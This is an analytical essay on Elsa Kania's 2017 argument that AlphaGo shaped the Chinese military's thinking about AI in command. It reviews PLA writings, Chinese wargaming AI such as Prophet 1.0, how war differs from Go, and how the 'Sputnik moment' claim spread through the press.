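# Elsa Kania's "AlphaGo and Beyond" and the claim that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment

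## AlphaGo and the argument of Kania's essay

AlphaGo is a computer program that Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world. Elsa Kania (2017) argued in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the program's success had influenced how the Chinese military thought about AI in war, especially in command. Her essay appeared on 5 June 2017 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

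That summer, journalists began to call the same victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that jolted the United States in 1957, and credited them with producing the national AI plan that China's government issued on 20 July 2017. This claim needs different evidence from Kania's. Hers is about what military officers and theorists thought, so their writings can support it or count against it. Those writings would not be enough to show why the government adopted a policy.

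### How AlphaGo played, and whom it beat

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to capture each other's stones and surround empty space, which counts as territory. The game began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Its rules are simple, but the board allows about 10^170 positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). No program can examine every line of play, and before AlphaGo the best Go programs played only at amateur level.

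DeepMind's solution was to examine far fewer lines of play and choose them well. The possible continuations of a game form a tree that branches into every legal move at each turn until the game ends. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe how two neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) reduce how much of this tree the program has to search. The policy network predicts likely next moves, so the search follows only a few branches at each turn. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can judge a move without reaching the end of the game. Guided by both networks, AlphaGo simulates many continuations and plays the move that does best in them.

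DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. To train the network to beat experts and not just copy them, DeepMind then had versions of it play thousands of games against each other and used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, to strengthen the choices that led to wins. The value network learned from these games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the finished program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

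The match against Lee Sedol in Seoul ended on 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing the fourth game, according to Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. In the second game, professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Kania later emphasized the program's capacity to find tactics that people had missed.

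Ke Jie played AlphaGo at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, between 23 and 27 May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. Okun (2017) reported from Wuzhen, in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, that this newer version had trained entirely on games that earlier versions played against themselves. Kania's description of a program trained partly on human games therefore fits the 2016 version better than the one that had just beaten Ke. After the match, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that DeepMind was retiring AlphaGo from competition.

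Few people in China could watch Ke lose. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that the authorities had orally ordered their organizations not to broadcast the event live, and a streaming company in Shanghai recalled its staff from Wuzhen after receiving the ban on 19 May. A written directive that circulated online banned live text commentary and photography as well as video, according to the news report *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017), though Quartz could not trace who had issued it. Some streaming sites copied the moves onto their own boards instead. The government gave no reason for the ban. Kania suggests that the sensitive subject may have been Google, which had closed its Chinese search service in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and cyberattacks. This would fit with Quartz's report that one of the journalists had orders not to mention Google's name at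 all. This possibility makes the ban weak evidence of official alarm about AI.

### The essay of 5 June 2017

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission. In 2017 Kania studied the PLA as an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group. She had graduated from Harvard College and spent 2014–15 in Beijing on a scholarship. The biography now attached to the essay is from a later date and lists her at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In February 2017 she had testified on Chinese military AI to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That testimony, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), contains much of the essay's argument, with footnotes that the essay lacks.

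Kania begins with national strength. China's best players had lost to a foreign program, which the leadership "could have" found awkward. For the moment, AlphaGo was a prominent display of what American AI could do, although the laboratory that built it was British with an American owner. She did not think the American lead was safe. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were doing advanced work, China had passed the United States in the number of AI papers published and cited, and its leaders wanted to dominate the field for military as well as economic reasons. She asserts all of this without much qualification, though in the testimony she had noted that the quality of the two countries' research was hard to compare.

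She then turns to how the PLA expects war to change. From the 1990s on, it set out to build a force around information technology, which it called informatization. "Intelligentized" warfare (智能化) is its term for the next stage, in which AI will be as central as information technology is today. Kania acknowledges in the testimony that "smart" would also work as a translation, but she preferred the clumsier word because it parallels "informatized" and because a Chinese military journal had used it. The essay cites Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, who believed that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization" and that a profound military revolution might follow. His views are good evidence that senior officers took AI seriously, but not of AlphaGo's influence, since in Kania's account he attributes the new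 era to rapid advances in AI generally.

Kania brings AlphaGo into the military argument in the next paragraph. She writes that the PLA had traditionally learned from other countries' wars, but that its current thinking about military AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game". This is the boldest claim in the essay, and she states it without hedging. She is more cautious in the next sentence, writing that Lee Sedol's defeat "appears to have captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels" and led to high-level seminars and symposiums on the subject.

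The seminars are the strongest evidence here because meetings leave records. They show that AlphaGo gave officers an occasion to discuss AI. It is harder to establish whether AlphaGo changed their views. Some officers may have already held the same views and found the match a vivid way to express them. The essay is too short to settle this question, and Kania does not try to.

In Kania's reading, PLA strategists took from the match a lesson about command decision-making, in which a commander judges the situation, compares plans and chooses one. They believed AlphaGo's victory was a turning point because a machine had handled analysis and strategy of a complexity "comparable to that required in warfare", and might surpass the human mind at it. Kania herself describes AlphaGo as "narrow" AI, tailored to one task, although she expects its techniques to spread to others. She leaves aside an obvious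 difficulty with the analogy. Both Go players can see the whole board and neither can change the rules, whereas a commander usually knows only part of what the enemy has and where it is.

Kania's argument then goes further. "Certain PLA thinkers", she writes, expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. If machines find targets, weigh options and react faster than people can, a force that waits for a person's decision will be slower than one that does not. Keeping a human "in the loop", so that a person must decide before the system acts, was supposed to be a safeguard, but in such a war it "could become a liability", and AI might have to take over more of command. Each step in this reasoning is conditional, and Kania attributes the forecast only to some writers, not to the PLA as an institution. She later used the phrase as the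 title of a long report, *Battlefield Singularity* (November 2017).

Kania ended by asking whether the PLA's approach to autonomous weapons would differ from that of the United States, including on "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep real authority over the use of force. She wrote that this could not yet be answered. She also saw possible harm to strategic stability (roughly, a military balance that gives neither side a reason to strike first) and called for more analysis and for talks between the two countries. She returned to stability that September in another Lawfare piece, *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017).

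Later retellings attribute things to the essay that are not in it. The phrase "Sputnik moment" does not appear. Kania analyzed wargaming, the rule-based simulation of conflict that militaries use to train officers and test plans, only in later work. The essay also does not explain the national AI plan, which came out 45 days after it. Kania lists Chinese AI policies that already existed or were in preparation, including a national deep learning laboratory and a large research project called "AI 2.0", but she does not attribute any of them to AlphaGo.

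### Earlier and later versions of the argument

Kania had made the case before the Lawfare essay. She told the commission on 23 February 2017 that the PLA considered AlphaGo's success a turning point, in words that she reused almost unchanged in June. The line about a war and a game appeared in March in *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, published by The National Interest. The Lawfare essay followed on 5 June. The Strategy Bridge published the longest of the articles, *数字化* (the title opens with the Chinese for "digitalization"), three days later. It describes the PLA's thinking as "deeply informed" by the game.

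Kania had already published the argument twice before Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen. The argument rests on the PLA's reaction to the 2016 Lee Sedol match, and the Wuzhen games gave her little more than a topical opening. The essay appeared nine days after Ke's defeat, too soon to be good evidence of how the defeat affected the Chinese military.

The other versions also mention the Third Offset, which the Lawfare essay leaves out. This was a Pentagon effort to preserve the American military edge through new technology, including AI, and the PLA followed it closely. In the testimony, Kania dates the PLA's talk of a coming AI revolution "especially" from the announcement of the Third Offset. In another article from early 2017, The National Interest's *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, she presents the Third Offset and AlphaGo together as spurs to PLA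 strategists. That version seems more defensible to me because the PLA has always studied its rivals' defense programs. The line "not by a war but by a game" is more striking partly because it omits the Third Offset.

Kania's footnotes show that some of her general statements rest on few sources. For the view that AlphaGo was a turning point, she cites one PLA author in the testimony and a different one in the Strategy Bridge. For the battlefield singularity, she cites the same single article in both. A reader of the Lawfare text alone could easily assume that more writers held these views. Having few sources does not make her wrong, and the testimony also cites a 2016 commentary by the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department that drew a lesson for command from AlphaGo's win. That commentary supports her reference to "the highest levels" better than any individual's article does.

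Kania said more about human control in the companion articles than in the essay. In the March article, she observed that American worries about keeping a human in the loop seemed less common in PLA writing. In the Strategy Bridge, she suggested why the PLA might rely on machines. She wrote that its commanders centralized authority, were reluctant to delegate, and sometimes bypassed the chain of command to direct small units themselves, a habit she linked to distrust. The PLA had also struggled to recruit and educate good officers. AI could look to the PLA like a way around these problems. She presented this as a possibility and cited no PLA author who proposed it.

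Nine years later, the question she called unanswerable has at least a partial answer. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published in the PLA's official newspaper between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles stating outright that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew proportionally less, from 967 articles to 2,513. The newspaper has affirmed commanders' authority more and more often, so the official position has not drifted toward taking people out of command. Lim counted keywords in a newspaper that prints only what the PLA authorizes, so the results show its public commitments but not what officers privately believe.

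Lim doubts that the commitment will hold, for a reason similar to the one Kania gave in the Strategy Bridge. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Their removal left the Central Military Commission with two members, Xi Jinping and a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders' competence.

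## What Chinese military writers and wargame designers took from AlphaGo

Kania presents her fullest evidence in *Battlefield Singularity*, which the Center for a New American Security published in November 2017. Its endnotes give the dates of most of the Chinese articles she used, and often the author's post, so readers can check who in the PLA wrote about AlphaGo, how soon after the match they wrote, and what the PLA had been writing and building before it.

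### From the board to the battlefield

On 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, China Military Online published an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Kania cites Chen for the idea of a battlefield singularity. In her summary, once combat outpaces the human mind, a commander moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop" (人在回路上), keeping ultimate authority over machines that otherwise act on their own. Machines would do most of the fighting, and people would remain as planners, administrators and commanders.

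Chen's argument does not depend on Go. He was forecasting machines that win by deciding faster than their opponents, but AlphaGo won by choosing better moves. Go players take turns, so thinking faster earns no extra moves. Three days is also very little time for a match to shape a theory of future war. The article shows that a PLA writer expected the singularity, but it is poor evidence that AlphaGo was the reason.

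On 2 April 2016, less than three weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, editors at the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and what it meant for military command. The participants came from three of the PLA's leading research and teaching institutions: the National University of Defense Technology, the National Defense University, and the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission.

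The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department was the most senior body to draw a lesson from AlphaGo. In an August 2016 article in the Party journal Qiushi, it wrote that AlphaGo's win had demonstrated AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. But the article was mainly about remarks Xi Jinping had made while inspecting the PLA's joint operations command center. The department wanted a better joint command system that used big data and cloud computing as well as AI, and it cited AlphaGo as an example of what AI could do.

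In a January 2017 article, Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, asked whether AI would command future wars. Kania cites her, among others, for the view that AlphaGo marked a turning point. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked whether AI could replace commanders in an article in the PLA's official newspaper on 8 June 2017. It appeared three days after the Lawfare essay, so Kania could use it only in the November report.

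Chen and Zhou compare the board to the battlefield, the game to the art of war, and the player to a commander facing "a mighty army". If the comparison holds, software that plans moves in Go might also model a military operation, simulate it, and improve the plan before anyone carries it out. It could give a commander recommendations quickly and make up for human physical and psychological weaknesses.

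Kania also draws on this article, in which PLA writers made the comparison most explicitly, for the main objections to it. Learning algorithms need a great deal of data, and an army struggles to assemble complete data on its own forces and has even more trouble getting it on an enemy's. War is also unpredictable, and the "art of command" still seemed beyond automation.

### Interest that came before the match

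The PLA's interest in military AI is much older than AlphaGo. In the late 1980s, its researchers began applying expert systems (programs that reason from a human specialist's rules) to the study of military operations, as Kania notes in *Learning Without Fighting*, a 2019 China Brief article on wargaming. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, had been writing about "intelligentized" warfare since at least the early 2000s, when he published a book on it. His newspaper article announcing the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution" appeared on 28 January 2016, before AlphaGo played Lee.

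Other endnotes in *Battlefield Singularity* also show Chinese military interest in intelligent warfare that predates AlphaGo. *Outline for Combat Forces Development*, a 2012 volume from the Military Science Press, anticipated "informatized intelligent warfare". In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who headed the PLA's informatization department, described intelligentization as the third stage of China's information revolution, after digitalization and networking. In April of that year Beijing hosted a first forum on intelligent command and control. Kania writes that PLA theorists were "starting" to distinguish humans in the loop from humans on it, but the paper she cites, on controlling drones, dates from 2010.

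The PLA had also been building command software. Liu Zhong, of the National University of Defense Technology, began working in 2006 to make the PLA's command systems more automated, so that staffs could plan and decide faster. By December 2015 his team had finished a new system and some units had received it, at least for trials. The Chinese press called it an "external brain" for commanders. Kania found no detailed account of what it could do, so it may have involved much less AI than the nickname implies. Still, the project shows that the PLA was funding machine help with command a decade before the match in Seoul.

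American projects were another influence. Deep Green, which Kania dates to the mid-2000s, was a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, meant to generate courses of action for a commander, evaluate them, and predict the results of each decision. This is much closer to what PLA authors wanted from AI than a Go program is. But the two Chinese studies of Deep Green that Kania cites date from July and December 2016, so they are not evidence that the PLA was examining it before the AlphaGo match. AlphaGo may even have prompted researchers to return to an older American idea.

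The Third Offset, the Pentagon's technology drive, seems to have drawn the PLA's attention before AlphaGo did. Kania cites Pang's January 2016 article as evidence that PLA researchers were tracking it. Chinese military writers also seem to have kept citing it for longer. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Michael Dahm, a retired U.S. Navy intelligence officer, surveyed articles in official PLA media from 2019 and early 2020. He found that the writers often cited the Third Offset and Russian progress in unmanned systems to argue that China was behind and had to hurry. He does not mention AlphaGo, but he chose the articles himself, so this is only weak evidence that AlphaGo had faded from the discussion.

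The PLA was therefore already thinking about AI in command before AlphaGo. In most of the articles, writers who already expected intelligentized warfare used AlphaGo as an illustration, and it was a very good one because every reader had heard of it. Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, for example, opened *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017) with Ke Jie's defeat, then asked what AI meant for defense. He had already co-written a newspaper article on AI and intelligentized warfare that January, four months before Ke played.

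AlphaGo plausibly also sped up the PLA's move toward AI. Without the match, the April workshop is unlikely to have met when it did, and the Joint Staff Department might have argued for AI less confidently. It is impossible to tell from these documents how much faster the PLA moved as a result, and progress in deep learning and the Third Offset were pushing it in the same direction at the same time. Kania's line that the PLA's thinking had been influenced "not by a war but by a game" is too strong if it means that the game was the main cause.

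### Doubts and disagreements inside the PLA

In footnotes to *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania wrote that the PLA had no formal AI strategy and no agreed body of theory, and that its technical officers and operational commanders probably saw AI differently. She thought it unlikely that PLA thinkers agreed about taking humans out of the loop, but she was struck that some of them discussed the possibility openly.

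Some PLA authors warned against the excitement about AI. In September 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence" on China Military Online. Kania cites it for the view that AI is not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose applications based on real military needs. Li also saw uses for AI. Two months earlier, he had co-written an article on how it could help small, isolated units, even with ideological work and psychological counseling.

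The PLA's command culture could either encourage or discourage the use of AI in command. Kania had earlier suggested that senior officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome AI as a way to bypass them. In *Battlefield Singularity*, she adds that leaders who dislike delegating to people may also dislike delegating to software. Party leaders may also see a system they cannot fully control as a political risk. Kania mentions two chatbots that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, shut down in 2017 after they criticized the Party. A commander who wants to control everything might use AI to gather information and issue orders but refuse to let it make decisions.

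Dahm thinks Western analysts are wrong to picture the PLA as a Soviet-style force that would be helpless if it lost contact with headquarters. He argues that the PLA tries to build command into its plans and equipment before the fighting begins, so that units know what to do when communications fail. If so, AI would matter most in planning, where it could help staffs calculate how an operation would turn out. This fits with the PLA's heavy use of wargames, where AlphaGo's influence is also easiest to see.

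### Wargame programs after AlphaGo

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and few of its officers have combat experience, so they use wargames as a partial substitute. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University led the development of the PLA's computerized wargames, and after AlphaGo he worked on adding AI to them. One aim was a better "blue force", the PLA's name for the side that plays the enemy. An opponent that invents its own tactics should be harder to beat than one that follows a script, and AlphaGo had surprised professional players with moves they had not considered.

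Hu wrote about the "man-machine game" and future war in the PLA's newspaper nine days after the Lee Sedol match. In 2017 he and two colleagues published a paper on AlphaGo's breakthrough and the challenges of wargaming. But he too was interested in AI before AlphaGo, having studied it as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s. PLA-affiliated researchers had also published a design for AI in wargaming in 2015. Kania is suitably modest in China Brief, writing that AlphaGo "appears to have served as an inspiration of sorts".

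The first public test took place in September 2017, at a forum in the National Defense University's joint operations college. A program called Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams 7–1 with no human help during play. That December it beat top teams again, 3–1. In April 2018 a rocket research academy held a contest in which an "AI commander" called Xiao Yi beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University 6–2. These contests copied AlphaGo's format, a public match between people and a machine, but not necessarily its methods.

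Prophet's 7–1 score suggests a real advantage over the human players, but the other two results could easily be luck. If the humans and the machine were equally good and every game were a coin toss, the machine would still win at least seven games out of eight about 3.5% of the time, at least six out of eight about 14% of the time, and at least three out of four about 31% of the time. Xiao Yi's opponents came from a research academy and a university, so its win is little evidence of how it would do against experienced commanders.

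The programs won under rules that the designers had written into a computer, and a program can learn to exploit such rules in ways that would fail in real combat. According to Kania, organizers planned to move from simpler land battles to naval, air and cyber scenarios. She expected that going from any of these games to real combat would be difficult, and worried that the PLA might overestimate how far the lessons carried over.

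### How war differs from Go

The best account of the gap comes from the institute that built Prophet. In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) list six features that make a game hard for a machine. Wargames have all six. Of the games that AI had already mastered, Go has two and StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, has four.

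The two that Go shares with wargames are long games and strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Even here the scale differs. A Go player makes about 150 decisions in a game, while a wargame takes thousands. The other four features are missing from Go altogether:

- **Hidden information.** In a wargame, terrain and limited sight hide enemy units, so a player has to guess where they are and what they will do.
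- **Coordination.** A Go player places one stone at a time. A wargame player directs many units at once, and their actions take different lengths of time to complete.
- **Unequal sides.** In Go both players have the same pieces and nearly equal chances. In some of the wargame scenarios that Yin and colleagues describe, one side has better reconnaissance and the other has more tanks.
- **Chance.** Nothing in Go is random. In these wargames dice help to settle each attack, so the same order may destroy an enemy squad or do nothing. A lost unit does not come back, and one bad roll can decide the game.

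Having to coordinate units greatly increases the number of choices in a single round, as a rough calculation shows. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. If a commander has ten units, each with twenty options, such as moving in a certain direction or firing at a certain target, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible combined orders in one round, before the enemy has responded. A Go player would have to look between five and six moves ahead to face that many sequences.

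A large number of options does not by itself make a problem unsolvable for AI. Go also has too many possible positions to search in full, and AlphaGo succeeded by ignoring nearly all of them. Most of the ten trillion orders would be plainly foolish, and a good program could learn to skip them. Hidden information has not been a permanent barrier either. AI has beaten top professionals at poker and, with DeepMind's AlphaStar, at StarCraft, which also involves coordinating many units.

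The lack of data and fixed rules is a harder problem. AlphaGo could learn from many expert games and from playing against itself. Self-play works in Go because the rules are short, exact and never change, so a simulated game follows the same rules as a real one. No army has a comparable record of expert decisions from modern battles. It can simulate battles instead, but the program will then learn whatever the designers assumed about weapons, morale and the enemy. If those assumptions are wrong, more training will make the program better at the simulation but not necessarily at fighting a real war.

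Self-play also works less well when the sides are unequal. The usual method trains both players in the same way, so each improves by facing the other. When one side is much weaker, its program may lose too consistently to learn much. Yin and colleagues, who submitted their review in 2021, knew of no published work that had solved this problem for wargames or dealt with the effects of chance.

According to their survey, most Chinese wargame programs at the time did not learn as AlphaGo had. Instead, programmers wrote the tactics of good human players into them as rules, an approach that needs little data and adapts more easily to new scenarios. Some of these programs reached professional level in particular scenarios. Two of the studies that did use AlphaGo-style trial and error tested it on very small, evenly matched fights, one with just two tanks. The Institute of Automation had gone further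 with AlphaWar, which learned partly by self-play. In 2020 it passed a Turing test against professional-level players, who could not reliably tell that they were facing a machine. Four years after the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo had given Chinese wargame designers a goal, but most were still pursuing it with older techniques.

*From Chess to Warfighting* (Hsieh, 2021), a paper from a Taiwanese defense institute, gives more of the credit to StarCraft. It argues that AI's performance in real-time strategy games drew both China and the United States into work on wargaming AI. This may explain some of the later investment, but it cannot explain Prophet, which was winning in 2017, two years before DeepMind published AlphaStar's results.

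### Command and wargaming AI since then

Intelligentization became official policy in October 2017, soon after Prophet's first win, when Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's national congress that the military should speed it up. But Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research judged in December 2024 that China still trailed the United States in military AI and could not reverse this in the short term, partly because of American technology controls. The institute expected the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation and finding new tactics for equipment it already had.

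Wargaming has only recently spread from research institutes to ordinary units. Tian Ruonan of the state broadcaster CCTV reported from an event in Xuchang, in central China, where 20 military units and academies demonstrated their wargames. That was the first year of large-scale wargaming trials across the armed forces. Tian mentions the ninth final of a national contest that began in 2017, so the report probably dates from 2025. The exhibitors showed dozens of systems based on the principle of "one war, one game", which means that designers write separate rules for each kind of battle. This is a practical way to make wargames more realistic, and it is nearly the opposite of the approach behind AlphaGo, whose designers had one fixed game to master.

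The broadcaster presented the next stage as cooperation between people and machines. PLA writers have taken a similar view of command. Those whom Dahm surveyed in 2020 insisted that people would still plan and start wars and should always stay in the dominant role. Lim later counted newspaper articles up to June 2026 and found that the PLA affirmed the human commander's final say more often over time. But this position is compatible with the arrangement that Chen Hanghui described in March 2016, in which a commander "on the loop" keeps the final say while machines make most of the decisions.

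## How AlphaGo came to be called China's Sputnik moment

Chinese military writers mostly used AlphaGo to illustrate ideas they already had. The journalists who called it China's Sputnik moment made a larger claim, about the Chinese state as a whole.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It was about the size of a beach ball and did little except transmit a radio signal. Americans tuned in to the signal and looked for the satellite in the night sky, and many concluded that their country had fallen behind. Within a year Congress had created the space agency NASA and put federal money into teaching science and mathematics. In 1969 American astronauts landed on the moon.

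Calling AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment therefore implies that its victories shocked people in China, that the shock convinced them China was behind, and that the government responded with an effort it would not otherwise have made, or not so soon. The last claim is the hardest to establish because a government may already have been planning what it announces after a shock. The two events also differ in that a rival government launched Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents, whereas a company developed AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

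### One report and two professors

The earliest known use of "Sputnik moment" for AlphaGo is in Paul Mozur's July 2017 New York Times report on China's national AI plan. Mozur relied on two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Other outlets soon repeated their account, but with different wording and strength.

Quartz reported that, according to the professors, the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions, although its opening paragraph said the defeats had propelled those ambitions "in no small part". It did not mention Sputnik, but Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* wrote that the "Go debacle has led China to a Sputnik moment", crediting the Times. On 3 August, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) called AlphaGo the second Sputnik and said the games had "galvanized the country's politicians".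 The following March, Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) attributed the Sputnik comparison to the professors and said the Go victories had led China to declare a race with the United States.

These accounts leave it unclear whether the professors or the newspaper thought of the comparison. The claim also became stronger as it spread, from AlphaGo playing a role in a plan to AlphaGo causing one. All four articles rely on the same two people, so they add nothing to the evidence in Mozur's report.

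The professors' account deserves some weight because, according to The Verge, they helped shape the plan and so may well have heard officials talk about AlphaGo. Advisers to the Chinese government would also understandably not want a foreign newspaper to name them. But they could know the politicians' motives only secondhand, and advisers who wanted more money for AI had good reason to bring up AlphaGo themselves. They may have accurately described how people argued for the plan but overestimated how much the matches mattered to the officials who approved it.

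### Kai-Fu Lee's account

Kai-Fu Lee told the story most fully in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Lee is a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China until 2009 and then became a venture capitalist in Beijing. He recalls that some Americans saw Ke Jie's defeat as another victory for Western technology companies. In Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where Lee has his office, people took AlphaGo's wins as "both a challenge and an inspiration".

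Lee's argument is strongest as an account of the technology industry. He writes that the match against Lee Sedol set off an AI "fever" in China. Students enrolled in advanced courses and streamed lectures by foreign researchers. Founders moved their startups into AI, or just rebranded them. Less than two months after Ke's last game, the government issued its plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Investors, entrepreneurs and officials were now all focused on one industry, and Lee believes they "can truly shake the world" when that happens in China.

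On this account, AlphaGo only had to make ambitious people want to enter AI, and the government could then add money and direction to a boom that was already under way. That is easier to believe than the claim that AlphaGo persuaded the cabinet by itself, because founders and students can change course within weeks of a match and governments usually cannot. Lee is also more careful than many who repeat the phrase, and says that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

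His account is weaker on the government. He mentions the plan directly after the fever, implying but not stating that the fever led to it. He also writes that by 2017 Chinese investors "had already responded to that call", supplying 48% of the world's venture funding for AI startups that year. The plan came out more than halfway through the year, so investors had probably committed much of that money before then.

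Lee also stood to gain if people believed that Chinese AI was booming with state backing. In a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said that his firm, Sinovation Ventures, invests almost exclusively in China and puts more money into AI than into anything else. *Divided We Fail*, a late 2018 Wired article, reports that he had been investing in Chinese AI quietly until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when nearly every major television station in the country asked him to comment. His investments also meant that he knew the founders he was describing.

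He has tended to be optimistic about China's position. In 2018 Axios described him as one of the main people claiming that China already matched the United States. The Wire China later judged that his prediction of two AI superpowers had not come true, and that most of the activity was in the United States. His memories of 2016 may still be accurate, but his optimism is a reason to look for other evidence of how large the reaction was.

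Even so, his version traveled well. The Asia Society and TVO, a Canadian broadcaster, both published the passage as an extract.

### Which match was the Sputnik moment?

Writers who use the phrase differ on which match they mean. The Star Tribune, in a review of Kai-Fu Lee's book, dated the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017, when Ke Jie lost his last game to AlphaGo. Newsweek (2019), drawing on Kai-Fu Lee, also chose Ke's defeat. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, chose Lee Sedol's defeat. So did a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, which called the jolt as dramatic as the original Sputnik, a stronger claim than Kai-Fu Lee makes. The table lists only a sample of uses.

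| Source | Date | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | July 2017 | Both |
| The Verge | August 2017 | Both |
| Axios | March 2018 | Both |
| Lee | 2018 | Both |
| Star Tribune | Undated review of Lee's 2018 book | Ke Jie, 2017 |
| Newsweek | January 2019 | Ke Jie, 2017 |
| Belfer Center | About 2020 | Lee Sedol, 2016 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Undated | Lee Sedol, 2016 |

The choice of match matters because neither fits the comparison well. The 2016 match had a large Chinese audience, and the government had 16 months to respond before it issued the plan, but the player who lost was South Korean. In 2017 China's own champion lost at home, but the authorities had banned live coverage, and the plan came only 54 days after his last game. A writer can easily combine the audience of the first match with the national humiliation of the second, and so describe a shock that did not happen in that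 form.

There is also some evidence that the second defeat was less of a shock. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* describes Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to about 50 preschoolers in Wuzhen. Qian had felt a sense of crisis after Lee Sedol lost, but after Ke lost, he said he was "indifferent to the results" and was thinking about how AI could help. He is only one teacher, and he had been worried about the future of Go, not about China's place in the world. Still, a second loss to the same program would probably surprise people less.

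Treating the 2017 match as the Sputnik moment can also make China's response look larger than it was. Newsweek wrote that the Chinese government and entrepreneurs had invested heavily in AI in the two years since Ke's loss, citing $4.5 billion in private investment. But that figure covers the five years ending in 2017, and most of that period came before the match.

### The 280 million viewers

Lee writes that the five games against Lee Sedol drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers. That would be about a fifth of the country's population, and writers often give no other evidence of a national shock. *Divided We Fail* repeats the figure. Hass and Balin, in a report for the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, write of "more than 280 million mostly Chinese viewers", which includes people outside China.

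The estimates from 2016 are much lower. Google put the Chinese audience for the first game at 60 million, according to The Jakarta Post (2016). After the match, Google wrote that "tens of millions" of people in China had watched live streams, and that a hashtag about the match had received 200 million pageviews on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. The number of people who viewed the hashtag could be much smaller, since one user can open the same page many times. Google was promoting the match, so it had good reason to publish a larger audience figure if it had one.

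The source of the 280 million figure is unclear. It may be a total for all five games, which would average 56 million a game, close to Google's estimate for the first. If so, it counts anyone who watched the whole match five times. Tens of millions of viewers would still be an unusually large audience for a board game, and enough to make AlphaGo widely known in China. But the size of the audience is not evidence that viewers were alarmed. Most presumably watched because they liked Go or were curious about the machine.

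### From Beijing's shock to Washington's

American writers soon used the story of China's alarm to raise alarm about American policy. In its July 2017 article, Axios pointed out that the US government, by its own count, had spent about $1 billion a year on unclassified AI research in 2015 and 2016. China seemed ready to spend several times as much, while the Trump administration was trying to cut science budgets. Axios wrote that the United States was "mostly wringing its hands".

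By 2019 the Sputnik comparison could also be applied to the United States. The Intercept (2019) criticized an article, published in the month of the moon landing's fiftieth anniversary, that asked "whether another Sputnik moment is around the corner", this time because of a feared Chinese breakthrough in AI.

Many people thought that surprise had come in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through problems nearly as well as the best American ones. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". This reversed the roles from 2017, with a Chinese company in the Soviet Union's place and the United States having to catch up or stay ahead. Like Lee, Andreessen invested in the AI companies of the country that was supposed to be shocked. Such investors may be sincere, but they also tend to benefit when a government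 decides it has to support its AI industry.
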